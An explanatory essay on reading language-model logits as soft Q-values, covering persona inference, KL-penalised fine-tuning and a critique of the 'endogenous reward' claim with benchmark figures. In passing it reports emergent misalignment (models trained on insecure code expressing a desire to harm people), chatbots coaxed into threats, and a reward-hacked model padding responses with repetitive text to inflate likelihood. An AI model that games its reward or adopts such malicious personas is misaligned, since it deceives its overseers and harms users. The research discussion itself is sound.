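In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that language models infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever probably wrote the text so far, and use them to predict what comes next. To illustrate this, Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles from an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. Each article listed ten statements that its author believed, without identifying the author.

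The network learned to keep each article consistent. Of the articles it wrote, 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second and 36% only the third. Halfway through an article, a simple probe could identify the kind of author from the network's hidden state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average hidden state for the first kind of author, it wrote that author's statements 89% of the time. Andreas concludes that the network can imitate individual authors but is not an agent with beliefs, since its articles contradict one another.

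Larger models seem to make similar inferences. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats the examples in a prompt as evidence for a persona, meaning a character with particular traits and views. It models their effect with Bayes' rule but discounts later examples, because language models learn less from them than an ideal Bayesian would. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) uses a chat model's hidden state to estimate how much weight the model gives each of several personas. As statements from one persona accumulated, that persona's weight reached 0.96 on average. Nobody knows the prior probabilities that a real model assigns to personas, so this result can't be compared with an exact calculation like the one in the table.

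The inferred author is the most promising candidate for whose values the logits describe, but early in a text there may be no single author to infer. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot asked to think of an object for a game of 20 questions. The chatbot gives answers consistent with its previous ones without choosing an object, so it may name a different object if the user regenerates the final reveal. The paper suggests that a model likewise maintains a distribution over characters and narrows it as the conversation continues. Until the distribution narrows, the logits blend the preferences of several characters.

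Comparisons between texts by different authors also mix the authors' values with how much each author wrote. If the first author wrote 99% of the training text, *xx* would have a log-probability 3.80 higher than *yy*, even though the second author likes *yy* as much as the first likes *xx*.

In fiction, the logits can describe the values of a story's implied author as well as those of its characters. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) quotes a story that a pretrained model continued, in which David gives a former colleague a lukewarm reference because he wants the same job. To predict the next sentence, the model needs to represent both David's ambition and the intentions of the implied author, who may want David to be found out. High logits for a continuation in which David is found out would describe the author's values rather than David's.

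Finally, the character may not have coherent values. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and requires the values to be consistent. It warns that an AI assistant's persona could be a patchwork of fragments from many speakers. The persona can also change during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default persona of chat models to one direction in their internal activity, and finds that some ordinary conversations move the model away from it. The logits at the start of a conversation might therefore describe a different character's values from the logits at the end.

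### A predictor that wants likely text

The logits may describe the network's own values, as though it wanted to write likely text, but this reading doesn't explain why the model has these particular probabilities. An agent whose reward is the log-probability the model assigns to its text, plus the entropy bonus, would behave exactly like the model. However, a reward of this kind exists for every full-support policy.

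The reading is also mistaken because forecasting an outcome is different from choosing it. A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain does not necessarily prefer rain. During pretraining, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and its score is the log of the probability it gave to the actual one. If we treat the network as an agent trying to score well, its action is the whole set of probabilities, and the logits are not the values of individual tokens.

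In the two-author example, a forecast of 0.82 for *x* after an opening *x* scores −0.47 on average. A forecast of 0.99 averages −0.84, because it scores so low whenever *y* comes next. The score therefore rewards accurate probabilities and does not reward giving the likelier letter a probability above its true frequency.

An agent that wanted good scores over the long run might also try to make future text easier to predict. Ordinary pretraining does not reward this, because people wrote the text in advance and the network's predictions cannot change it. A network could still develop such a goal for other reasons, but its logits alone would not be evidence of one.

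### No owner at all

The remaining possibility is that a pretrained model's Q-function describes no one's values. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to a simulator that produces characters who appear to have goals. In their view, the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own. When users coax a chatbot into making threats, the threats are evidence of which characters the model can produce, not of a hidden agenda.

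Marks and colleagues set out a range of views about chat models. At one extreme, the network has its own alien goals and plays the assistant only when that serves them. At the other, the network resembles an operating system or the laws of physics, running a simulation in which only the characters have goals. They say people usually take the second view of pretrained models, and they are unsure which view fits models after further training.

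For a pretrained model as a whole, the view that the values belong to no one fits the mathematics best, because the soft Bellman equation holds whether or not anybody is maximising a reward. The goals of the characters the model plays still matter, though. Shanahan and colleagues note that once a chatbot can send emails, the difference between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot". Someone who wants to predict those emails would do better to study the character that the context suggests than the reward that the logits imply across all contexts.

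### Knowledge, habit and error

Even when a text has a single known author, a word's probability reflects more than the author's preferences. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot whose training data end before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. Asked for the current champions, it answers "France", the winner in 2018. "France" has the higher logit because of when the data end, not because of any support for France.

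An author's habits and mistakes also affect the values implied by their text. If an author misspells a word in 2% of cases, a soft-optimal agent with the same behaviour would value the correct spelling 3.89 more than the misspelling at α = 1. If the author becomes more careless and misspells it in 10% of cases, the gap falls to 2.20, even though the author wants to spell it correctly as much as before.

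Armstrong and Mindermann described an ambiguity between what an agent wants and how it plans. Soft optimality resolves it by assuming that every departure from the best action is deliberate randomness at a fixed temperature. This assumption poorly describes someone who believes something false or who types faster when tired. The problem gets worse with many authors, because each has different knowledge and makes different mistakes.

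### Events read as choices

Some training text records events that no author chose. A computer log contains program output, and a transcript contains other speakers' replies. Andreas also mentions text from automated processes that have no intentions. A pretrained model predicts all these tokens in the same way, and the soft Q reading treats each one as an action.

Suppose software tests fail in 80% of the logs where a programmer runs them. The model gives "fail" a probability of 0.8 and "pass" 0.2. Under the soft Q reading, "fail" then has a value 1.39 higher than "pass", even though the programmer wanted the tests to pass.

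This mistake also distorts the value of earlier choices. Suppose a safe edit to the program is worth 1, and a risky edit is worth 4 if the tests pass, which happens 20% of the time, and 0 otherwise. The risky edit has an expected value of 0.8, so the safe one is better. But if we treat the test result as a token that the agent picks, with a penalty of weight 1 for departing from the 20% pass rate, the risky edit appears to be worth log(0.2e⁴ + 0.8) = 2.46. Levine warned of this kind of error in decision problems with random outcomes. Text generation avoids it only if the agent writes every token.

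Counting only the agent's own tokens removes the apparent preference for failure, but the soft values no longer cancel along the transcript. Whenever an event turns out better or worse than expected, the total reward changes by the difference, but the log-probability of the agent's tokens does not include that difference. Two programmers who typed the same things would get the same score even if one was lucky and the other unlucky.

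*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) analyses a related mistake in the opposite direction, where a model treats its own choices as evidence about the world. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it, and a model learns from records of these games. The records do not include what the expert knew, so the model predicts that each box is opened half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize. If the model then chooses a box itself, it still predicts a prize with certainty, although its real chance of finding one is one half.

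They call this a self-delusion. The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the expert knew where it was, but the model chose at random. To avoid the error, the model should treat its own action as an intervention, updating its beliefs on the action's results but not on the fact that it took the action.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five slot machines. The best one paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert they modelled played the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In three runs of 20 rounds, an imitator that treated its own choices as evidence mostly repeated its early choices and settled on the best machine in only one run. An imitator that treated its choices as interventions explored more and mostly played the best machine by the end of each run.

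A language model has the same problem because its architecture doesn't distinguish its own tokens from the user's. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that keeps announcing cheeseburgers after a customer has corrected it, because its earlier announcements count as evidence about the menu. They expect the effect to be small when the context reveals most of what the original author knew.

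A model can be right to update on its own words. In the two-author example, this is how it continues in one author's style after sampling the first letter, and the resulting texts have exactly the right frequencies. Updating is a mistake when the author's choice reflected a fact about the world, such as where the prize was. So when a model confidently continues its own text, this may show only that a human who had written the same words would have known something.

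The two-author model would also continue with *x* 82% of the time if someone chose the first letter by a coin toss without disclosing it. Either author would ignore the result of the toss, whereas an agent who valued repetition would copy it. The model's behaviour matches the imaginary agent's better than either real author's, so an experiment on the model alone could appear to confirm a preference that neither author had.

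### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning with a reward adds a signal whose source is known. As earlier sections showed, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β is the reference distribution multiplied by exp(reward/β) and renormalised. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as a Bayesian update in which the pretrained model is the prior and the reward determines how much to revise the probability of each text.

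Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty matters more than maximising reward. Their reasons are that maximising reward alone makes the output degenerate, and that other methods that match a target distribution work well even though they aren't equivalent to reinforcement learning.

As an example of how this separates the sources of value, suppose a rater gives *yy* a reward of 1.39 (ln 4) and every other two-letter text a reward of zero, with β = 1.

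| Text | Pretrained probability | Fine-tuned probability | Fine-tuned log-probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *xx* | 0.41 | 0.18 | −1.69 | −0.80 |
| *xy* | 0.09 | 0.04 | −3.21 | −0.80 |
| *yx* | 0.09 | 0.04 | −3.21 | −0.80 |
| *yy* | 0.41 | 0.74 | −0.31 | 0.58 |

After fine-tuning, the log-probability of *xx* is still 1.52 higher than that of *xy*. This difference comes from the mixture of authors, not from the rater. The log-ratios of *xx* and *xy* are equal, and that of *yy* is higher by exactly 1.39. We can therefore attribute the log-ratio to the training signal, up to a constant for each prompt, even though we can't clearly attribute the logits to any one source. For single tokens, the log-ratio also includes a difference in soft values, as Rafailov and colleagues showed for DPO.

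The signal may also come from a group whose members disagree. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which annotators agreed with each other on only 68% and 72% of comparisons. A reward model trained on their judgements has a smaller version of the two-author problem, and it is also an imperfect proxy for what the annotators want.

The formula describes the end point of training, which developers may never reach. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a given distance from its starting point. If training stops early, the model's log-ratios only approximate the reward.

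When the model acts in an environment with its own randomness, even perfect training may not reach the formula's distribution. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the result for whole trajectories, but a policy may be unable to produce the reweighted distribution. In the software example, reweighting whole transcripts would make tests pass more often after the risky edit, but the agent can change only its edits.

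### How fine-tuning selects authors

Reweighting also changes how much the model imitates each author. Let Z_i be the average of exp(reward/β) over the texts of author i. After fine-tuning, author i's share of the texts is proportional to w_i Z_i, and the reward also reweights the author's own texts. In the example, Z is 1.03 for the first author and 3.43 for the second, so the second author's share rises from 50% to 77%.

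If the new shares carry over to a different prompt, the model will start with *x* only 28% of the time, so the log-ratio will favour *y* on a prompt the rater never saw. The rater might not share this preference, which comes from an inference about who is writing.

Marks and colleagues use the same idea to explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code also leads it to express a desire to harm people. Insecure code is more likely to come from a malicious or careless character, so training on it makes such characters more prominent. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the wider effect disappears. In the terms above, helpful authors would also write insecure code when asked, so the training does not shift the shares towards malicious ones.

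Evidence suggests that fine-tuning selects from characters the model has already learned. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for four traits from a model's hidden states early in pretraining, and these still changed the behaviour of the finished chat model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. But Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that fine-tuning is only an update over existing characters. Chat models also have some features that their pretrained versions lack, though in one study these made up less than 1% of the features.

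Fine-tuning can affect even a model's predictions of coin tosses. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message promising one task if a coin came up heads and another if it came up tails, then had the model predict the result. In one version, heads led to a question about dice and tails to a request for help poisoning a city's water supply. Anthropic's chat model Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its pretrained version typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

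The pretrained model thus treated the coin flip as an event, while the chat model predicted it almost as if it were a choice. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the network has preferences of its own, that it expects stories to go well for the assistant, or that the assistant's traits leak into text by other speakers. With even starting odds, the log-ratio in the water-supply example would favour heads by 4.48 at β = 1, although probably no one trained the model to care how a coin lands.

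## The claim that pretrained models contain a general reward model

A pretrained model's logits might predict which of two answers people will prefer, even if the logits don't describe any particular person's values. In June 2025, *Generalist Reward Models*, by Li and colleagues (not the team behind *Beyond Imitation*), claimed that every language model trained on next-token prediction already contains a general reward model, and that anyone can compute its rewards from the logits without further training. If so, developers could stop collecting human comparisons and training reward models on them.

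The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the claim in one sentence, without conditions. Another survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), includes an assumption that much of the argument depends on, namely that near-optimal experts wrote the training text.

### The likelihood under another name

The first result in *Generalist Reward Models* is that a trained model's logits maximise the average over the training text of

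Σ [Q(s,a) − α log Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/α)],

which is an objective for offline inverse reinforcement learning, meaning that the learner has only recorded behaviour. The bracket equals α log π(a|s), so the whole expression is α times the log-likelihood that next-token training already maximises. The proof consists of putting the two formulas side by side. Li and colleagues reach the objective by the route described earlier for supervised fine-tuning.

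The proposition is correct, but it leaves the per-state constants open, so it doesn't single out one reward.

The endogenous reward comes from applying the inverse soft Bellman operator to the logits as they stand:

r̂(s,a) = Q̂(s,a) − V(s′) = α log π̂(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′).

Along a response the soft values cancel, and if finished texts have no further value,

total reward = α log π̂(response) + V(prompt).

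Two responses to the same prompt share V(prompt). The endogenous reward therefore prefers whichever response the model considers more likely.

### What the preference theorem assumes

The theorem about judging involves an expert policy π_E that is soft-optimal for a true reward r*, and people whose choices between responses follow the Bradley–Terry formula with that same r*. Let ε be the largest error in the model's log-probability for any token in any state, and H the length of the responses. The model's predicted probability that people prefer one response to another is then wrong by at most αHε/2. The proof takes three steps:

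1. A response's log-probability is off by at most Hε, so its reward is off by at most αHε, apart from the prompt constant.
2. The gap between two responses is off by at most twice that.
3. The slope of the function σ never exceeds ¼, so the preference probability is off by at most a quarter of the error in the gap.

For 1,000 tokens, an error of 0.01 and α = 1, the bound is 5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would require errors below 0.0002 in every state, including texts that no expert would write. Actual errors may partly cancel, so a model could do much better than the bound.

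If the model matches the expert perfectly and α = 1, the theorem predicts that people prefer the first of two responses with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the expert's probabilities of writing each one. A response that the expert writes twice as often as the other should win two thirds of their comparisons. This is an empirical hypothesis that relates what one group of people writes to what another prefers, and it could easily be false.

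Soft optimality alone cannot support the hypothesis, since every full-support policy is soft-optimal for some reward. That reward must also be the one that guides the people who compare the answers. This is plausible if skilled writers produced the text for readers like those people, but much less plausible for a mixture of authors. If 70% of forum answers repeat a common misconception and 30% correct it, each in a standard wording, the misconception has a reward 0.85 higher than the correction.

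A suitable prompt can help by making the model predict a better-informed author. But the strength of the predicted preferences still depends on α, which can't be determined from the text. Log-probabilities of long answers can easily differ by 20, which at α = 1 implies near-unanimous preferences. Estimating a realistic α would require some of the comparisons the method is supposed to replace.

### Results on RM-Bench

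RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts. For the chat category, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers. For maths and code, they sampled several GPT-4o answers and kept a right one and a wrong one. Some safety prompts should be refused, while others are harmless questions that sound alarming and should be answered.

Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In "easy" comparisons the better response has the more elaborate style, in "hard" ones the worse response does, and in "normal" ones the styles match.

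Li and colleagues computed the endogenous reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used the same model for rival methods that need no training, such as asking it whether a response is good ("yes/no question") or whether one response is better than another ("pairwise question"). The table shows the accuracy of these methods and of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the trained reward models they list.

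| Comparisons | Endogenous reward | Skywork (trained) | Yes/no question | Pairwise question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 84.7 | 69.5 | 60.1 | 55.1 |
| Maths | 56.7 | 60.6 | 58.5 | 50.8 |
| Code | 53.2 | 54.5 | 36.8 | 50.6 |
| Safety | 91.2 | 95.7 | 86.4 | 80.4 |
| Easy | 86.9 | 89.0 | 70.7 | 70.3 |
| Normal | 74.4 | 74.7 | 65.3 | 62.3 |
| Hard | 49.4 | 46.6 | 57.8 | 51.7 |
| Reported average | 70.2 | 70.1 | 64.6 | 61.4 |

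The endogenous reward matches a trained reward model without any preference training, which is impressive, but its lead of 0.1 points is not meaningful. The Skywork average gives the four categories equal weight, while the endogenous reward's average is close to what we get by weighting each category by its number of prompts. The endogenous reward leads 71.5 to 70.1 if both averages use equal weights, but trails 70.3 to 72.1 if both are weighted by prompts. The Skywork figure also comes from a ranking published in October 2024, so the comparison leaves out newer reward models.

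Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was tuned to follow instructions after pretraining, and some of its ability to judge may come from that tuning. The RM-Bench result is therefore weak evidence about what next-token prediction on ordinary text produces. Li and colleagues called their experiments initial and promised more, but their paper was still in its first version in late 2026.

### The score that the benchmark measured

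A larger problem is that the scores were not the total rewards in the theorem. According to an appendix to *Generalist Reward Models*, Li and colleagues multiplied the reward of the h-th token by 0.93^(h−1) on RM-Bench, with a minimum weight of 0.03. The weight falls from 1 at the first token to its minimum at the 50th, so in a 400-token response, the first 49 tokens have 57% of the total weight.

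The stated reason for the unequal weights is that early tokens influence later ones. But with unequal weights the soft values no longer cancel, so the ranking depends on the overall level of the raw logits, which next-token training does not constrain. Two models with identical probabilities could therefore rank the same responses differently.

The results confirm that the score behaves very differently from log-probability. Correct chat answers average 40 tokens in the concise style, while wrong ones with Markdown average 489. Log-probability falls with every token, so it should nearly always favour the concise answer and therefore do well on hard comparisons and badly on easy ones. The endogenous reward showed the opposite pattern, scoring 49.4% on hard comparisons and 86.9% on easy ones.

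In Liu and colleagues' results, reported earlier, DPO models scored by plain log-probability did about as well as guessing on RM-Bench. Those models differ from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the weights may not explain the whole gap. Still, the first few words of a response often show whether it refuses a request, so a score that emphasises the opening would work well on safety prompts.

On Multifaceted-Bench, a collection of comparisons that reflect varied user preferences, the weights were 0.95^(h−1) with no minimum, so over 90% of the weight falls on the first 50 tokens. The endogenous reward averaged 59.3%, compared with 56.9% for the pairwise question. Its advantage ranged from 6.9 points on Chatbot Arena conversations to 0.3 points on UltraFeedback. The appendix gives no reason why the settings differ between benchmarks.

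### Changing the prompt

If the endogenous reward depends on a prompt, a user can change the scoring criteria by changing the prompt. Li and colleagues tested this on a dataset with separate preferences for four professional domains, using a different system prompt for each domain. The table gives accuracy for each combination of system prompt and domain.

| System prompt | Academic | Business | Literature and art | Entertainment |
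|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 76.9 | 67.2 | 57.5 | 52.6 |
| Business | 65.1 | 69.2 | 51.4 | 51.2 |
| Literature and art | 32.0 | 32.9 | 63.0 | 36.1 |
| Entertainment | 30.4 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 72.1 |

Each prompt works best on its own domain. Under the literature prompt, the model rejects the preferred academic answer 68% of the time, so changing the prompt can reverse the model's preference.

A ranking of answers that changes with the prompt is useful for personalisation, and a fixed reward model cannot provide one. But academic-sounding text is more likely after an academic prompt, whether or not its content is good. The test therefore mainly measures how well an answer fits the prompt, which a next-token predictor should be good at. This dependence on the prompt also makes the phrase "general reward model" harder to interpret, because the model has no single ranking of answers.

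### Length and wording

Suppose an author answers a question with just "Yes" 10% of the time, and otherwise writes one of a million equally good explanations. "Yes" has a log-probability of −2.3 and each explanation −13.9. The endogenous reward at α = 1 is therefore 11.6 higher for "Yes" than for any explanation, even though the author gives an explanation 90% of the time.

A soft-optimal agent would behave like this author because it gets an entropy bonus of 13.8 for choosing at random among a million texts. The human author gets no such bonus and presumably writes explanations because they are more helpful. The soft Q reading wrongly attributes this preference for a type of answer to variety.

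Different wordings of an answer cause a similar problem even when length is equal. Suppose a model assigns a total probability of 0.6 to the correct answer, divided equally among ten wordings, and 0.2 to a wrong answer that has one standard wording. Each correct wording then has a probability of 0.06, so the wrong answer's log-probability is about 1.2 higher than that of any correct wording. The correct answer is three times as likely overall, but comparing individual responses ranks the wrong answer first.

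We could add up the probabilities of all the wordings of an answer, but a long answer has too many to list. Pan and colleagues connect this problem to the token-level decision process, in which even a tiny change of wording leads to a state the reward model has probably never seen. They suggest this helps explain why reward scores can vary a lot between near-identical texts.

Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens is a common correction for length, but it departs from the theory and can penalize short texts. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) found that the first tokens of a story are hard to predict when the scoring model has not seen the writing prompt. These tokens make up a larger share of the average in a short text. The one-word story "Silence" scored −6.2 per token, compared with about −2 for typical stories. Putting the prompt before the story reduced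 the distortion.

Averaging log-probability over tokens removes the penalty on long answers, but it doesn't make likelihood a measure of quality. It can also favour long, repetitive text, because repetition is easy to predict. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), a model received a bonus for average likelihood whenever its response passed an automatic check. Its average log-probability per token rose from −1.50 to −0.68, while its rated quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of two-token sequences that were unique fell from 71% to 18%.

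### Likely text and good text

Log-probability is still informative about some kinds of quality. In the maths tests described earlier, selecting solutions by log-probability gave correct ones more often than random choice did. A false statement inserted into a correct answer will often have a low log-probability, which may explain why the endogenous reward did so well on RM-Bench's chat category.

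Log-probability seems much less useful for identifying excellent writing. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 10,000 pieces of writing from a fine-tuned model. A panel of three language models picked out the exceptionally good sentences. Their average log-probability was −1.11, slightly below the −1.08 for ordinary sentences. Selecting the same number of sentences from each text by log-probability recovered 20.7% of the panel's choices.

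Wang and colleagues then added a second term to the reward, a constant times (1 − π_s)^λ log(π_s/π_b), where π_s is the fine-tuned model and π_b is the same model before fine-tuning. The log-ratio is higher for words that fine-tuning on good writing made more likely, and the factor (1 − π_s)^λ reduces the effect for words that are almost certain. The good sentences now scored higher than the others (−0.80 against −0.93), and the share found rose to 35.8%. The judges were language models rather than people, but as with DPO, the improvement came from comparing two models.

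Nik Khah and Bahreini review earlier studies that support the same conclusion. Human writing is not the most probable text, and generated text is worse when its likelihood is very high or very low. An ideal score would therefore penalise text that is too predictable or too surprising, but log-probability always rewards predictability.

Li and colleagues acknowledge a related risk that a model may reward false or harmful statements that fit the patterns in its training data. They suggest occasional corrections from people or fixed rules.

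*LC-ERD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem "mimetic bias" and corrects it with verified answers. The method samples 64 solutions to each problem and keeps those whose final answer passes a check. It combines these solutions into a consensus distribution over next tokens, then rewards the model for moving closer to it. With this method, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved from 46.2% to 65.2% on the MATH benchmark. Training with the endogenous reward reached 53.9%, and training with a generative verifier reached 56.8%.

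The comparison favours the new method, because the answer check supplies information about correctness that log-probabilities lack. In Chen and colleagues' reward formula, the pretrained model's soft values cancel out, leaving each token's log-probability and a term for the distance from the consensus. Forcing the probabilities to sum to one fixes the probabilities but not the per-state constants, so they are wrong to argue that the softmax removes the ambiguity in the reward.

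### Asking the model for a verdict

A generative verifier is a language model that reads a question and an answer, followed by a prompt such as "Is this answer correct?" Its score for the answer is the probability that it replies "Yes". Li and colleagues regard this score as a special case of the endogenous reward, in which "Yes" is the response being scored.

The endogenous reward for "Yes" only partly matches a verifier's score. The reward is α log π(Yes) plus the soft value of all the text before "Yes", while the verifier's score omits the soft value. That text includes the answer under review, so the soft values differ between two candidate answers and do not cancel when the answers are compared.

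The log-probability of an answer estimates how likely someone is to write it, whereas the probability of "Yes" estimates how likely someone is to endorse it when asked. A model trained on both a popular misconception and many corrections of it could give the misconception a high probability as an answer and still reply "No" when asked whether it is true. Using the probability of "Yes" also avoids the problems with length and wording, because the score no longer includes the answer's own probability.

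The further question seems to matter a lot. *LaSeR* (2025) measured how likely two pretrained models were to produce the word "Yes" directly after an answer, with no question in between. Across 300 problem-answer pairs, the log-probability hardly varied. Whatever the models could have said about correctness had almost no effect on that token when nothing in the text made a verdict relevant.

With a suitable prompt, even purely pretrained models can judge text to some extent. Nik Khah and Bahreini showed models two stories, labeled "A" and "B", and compared the probabilities the models gave to each label as the answer to which was better. They tested two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the pretrained version through each stage of further training. Every version could reliably distinguish a story from a copy with its words shuffled. This is an easy test, but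 it is better evidence that a pretrained model contains a judge than results from an instruction-tuned model.

These verdicts were almost unrelated to predictability. The two stories in each pair that the OLMo-2 models judged differed by an average of 0.40 in log-probability per token, or 80 over a 200-token story. A judge that followed the endogenous reward at α = 1 would therefore pick the more predictable story almost every time. The pretrained OLMo-2 model was only 2.3 percentage points more likely to pick it. The pretrained model in the Zephyr family slightly favored the less predictable story, but the effect was not statistically clear.

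After further training, the models wrote stories that were 7 to 25% less surprising to a model from the other family, but as judges they favoured predictable stories about as much as before. Their judgements depended heavily on the wording of the question. When asked which story was more "creative", both pretrained models still passed the scrambling test, but all the trained versions failed. One trained version preferred the scrambled words 87% of the time, whereas ranking by log-probability would almost never favour them.

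Prompted verdicts can also depend on likelihood. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that language models overrated likely text and underrated unlikely text when grading grammar corrections and descriptions of data. Showing the models examples of strongly biased grades reduced the bias.

On RM-Bench, the endogenous reward did better than the yes/no question overall, but the yes/no question did better on maths and, by 8.4 points, on hard comparisons. The endogenous reward led by 16.2 points on easy comparisons, where the better answer also has the more elaborate style, and much of its overall lead came from these cases. It also led by 9.1 points on normal comparisons, where the styles match, so style does not explain the whole lead.

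If pretrained models already contained a complete reward model, training them to judge should add little. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared trained and off-the-shelf judges with 4 billion parameters by using each to train a policy. When the judges answered directly, the trained judge's policy peaked at an Elo rating of 961, compared with 476 for the off-the-shelf judge's policy. When the judges could reason first, the trained judge's policy peaked at 803 but later fell to 501, below the other policy's 542 at the same step. Training a judge can therefore help a great deal, but the advantage may disappear during long optimisation.

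A model may also contain reward information that appears in neither its log-probabilities nor its verdicts. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) trained classifiers on the hidden states of general language models and found that the classifiers could recover useful reward signals. Such a classifier has to learn which patterns in the hidden states indicate a good answer, whereas the endogenous reward uses a fixed formula. The classifiers' success would support the idea that pretrained models contain a lot of information about answer quality, but not the claim that their logits already express it as a reward.

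## Training a model on its own log-probabilities

A score that ranks existing answers fairly well can still be a bad training target, because training moves a model towards whatever text scores highest, including text on which nobody tested the score. The endogenous reward depends only on the model's own probabilities, so we can work out how training on it should change the model.

### What the best policy becomes

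Let π₀ be the model before training. Its endogenous reward for a complete response is α log π₀(response) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so the constant doesn't affect the choice between responses. The result of training on this reward depends on the other terms in the objective.

The reward was constructed to make π₀ the best policy under the original entropy bonus of weight α, so perfect training with that bonus leaves π₀ unchanged.

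With no bonus, the best policy always writes the single most likely response.

With a KL penalty of weight β for departing from π₀, the best policy is proportional to

π₀ exp(α log π₀ / β) = π₀^(1 + α/β).

If β equals α, training squares every response's probability and renormalises. A smaller β raises the probabilities to a higher power, and as β shrinks the result approaches that of training with no bonus. The table shows the results of these objectives for the earlier two-token model. It also includes a model that squares and renormalises the probabilities at each token separately, as halving the sampling temperature does.

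| Response | Entropy bonus (no change) | KL penalty, β = α | Squared at each token | No bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0 |
| *ab* | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0 |
| *ba* | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 1 |
| *bb* | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Opens with *a* | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0 |

Squaring the probabilities at each token makes *ba* less likely than before, even though it is the model's most likely response. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that raising token probabilities to a power differs in general from raising whole-response probabilities to that power. The whole-response method raises the probability of each continuation to the power and then weights a token by the sum. The token-by-token method adds up the continuations' probabilities before raising the sum to the power, so it favours tokens with many mediocre continuations.

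Squaring the probabilities of whole responses can also suppress long or varied answers. For example, the author from the previous section answers "Yes" 10% of the time and otherwise writes one of a million equally likely explanations. Squaring raises the probability of "Yes" to 99.99%, because each explanation was individually very unlikely. A KL penalty as strong as the reward therefore does little to protect such answers.

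### When the most likely text is empty

Machine translation researchers encountered this problem before anyone trained chatbots on their own likelihood. In 2019, Stahlberg and Byrne searched exhaustively for the most likely translation under a neural model and found that it was often empty. Ordinary translation programs avoided empty translations largely because their approximate search missed them.

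Reinforcement learning searches more thoroughly for high-probability responses. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) trained small chat models to maximise the log-probability that the starting model gives to a response, with no bonus or penalty. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 63.5% on MATH500 when they stopped training early, but only 19.6% at the end. They attribute the collapse to likelihood's bias towards short text. When they fixed the response length and left the end-of-text token out of the likelihood, the final score was 60.0%. Training on correct answers instead was stable and gave 66.9%.

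They also trained models towards powers of the starting distribution. High powers were unstable too, as the "Yes" example would suggest.

### The claim that self-training reduces error

Li and colleagues, who proposed the endogenous reward, nevertheless prove a theorem that supports training on it. As in their preference theorem, they assume that the expert is soft-optimal for a true reward, here between 0 and 1 for each token, and that a model imitates the expert with a log-probability error of at most ε on any of the H tokens. Up to constant factors, the expert's expected reward then exceeds the model's by at most H²ε. If reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest endogenous reward, the bound for that policy falls to Hε.

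The H² comes from the compounding errors of behavioural cloning, since a mistake at any of the H tokens can cost reward on all the later ones. The second bound has a different proof:

1. As in the preference theorem, the estimated reward of a whole response is wrong by at most αHε, apart from the prompt constant.
2. The trained policy scores at least as well as the expert on the estimated reward.
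3. Its true reward can therefore fall short of the expert's only through errors in scoring the expert's responses and its own, which add up to at most 2αHε.

Both results are upper bounds on how much reward each policy can lose, and the actual losses may be smaller. For 1,000 tokens, an error of 0.01 and α = 1, the bound is about 7,000 units of reward for the imitator, which is more than the 1,000 available, and 20 for the trained policy.

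The imitator's bound is also looser than it needs to be. The earlier limit of 0.05 from Hoeffding's lemma also applies to the KL divergence between the expert's and the imitator's responses. Pinsker's inequality, which converts a KL divergence into a limit on differences in probability, then lowers the bound on the loss to 158. This bound grows as H^1.5, so part of the claimed advantage comes from the method of proof.

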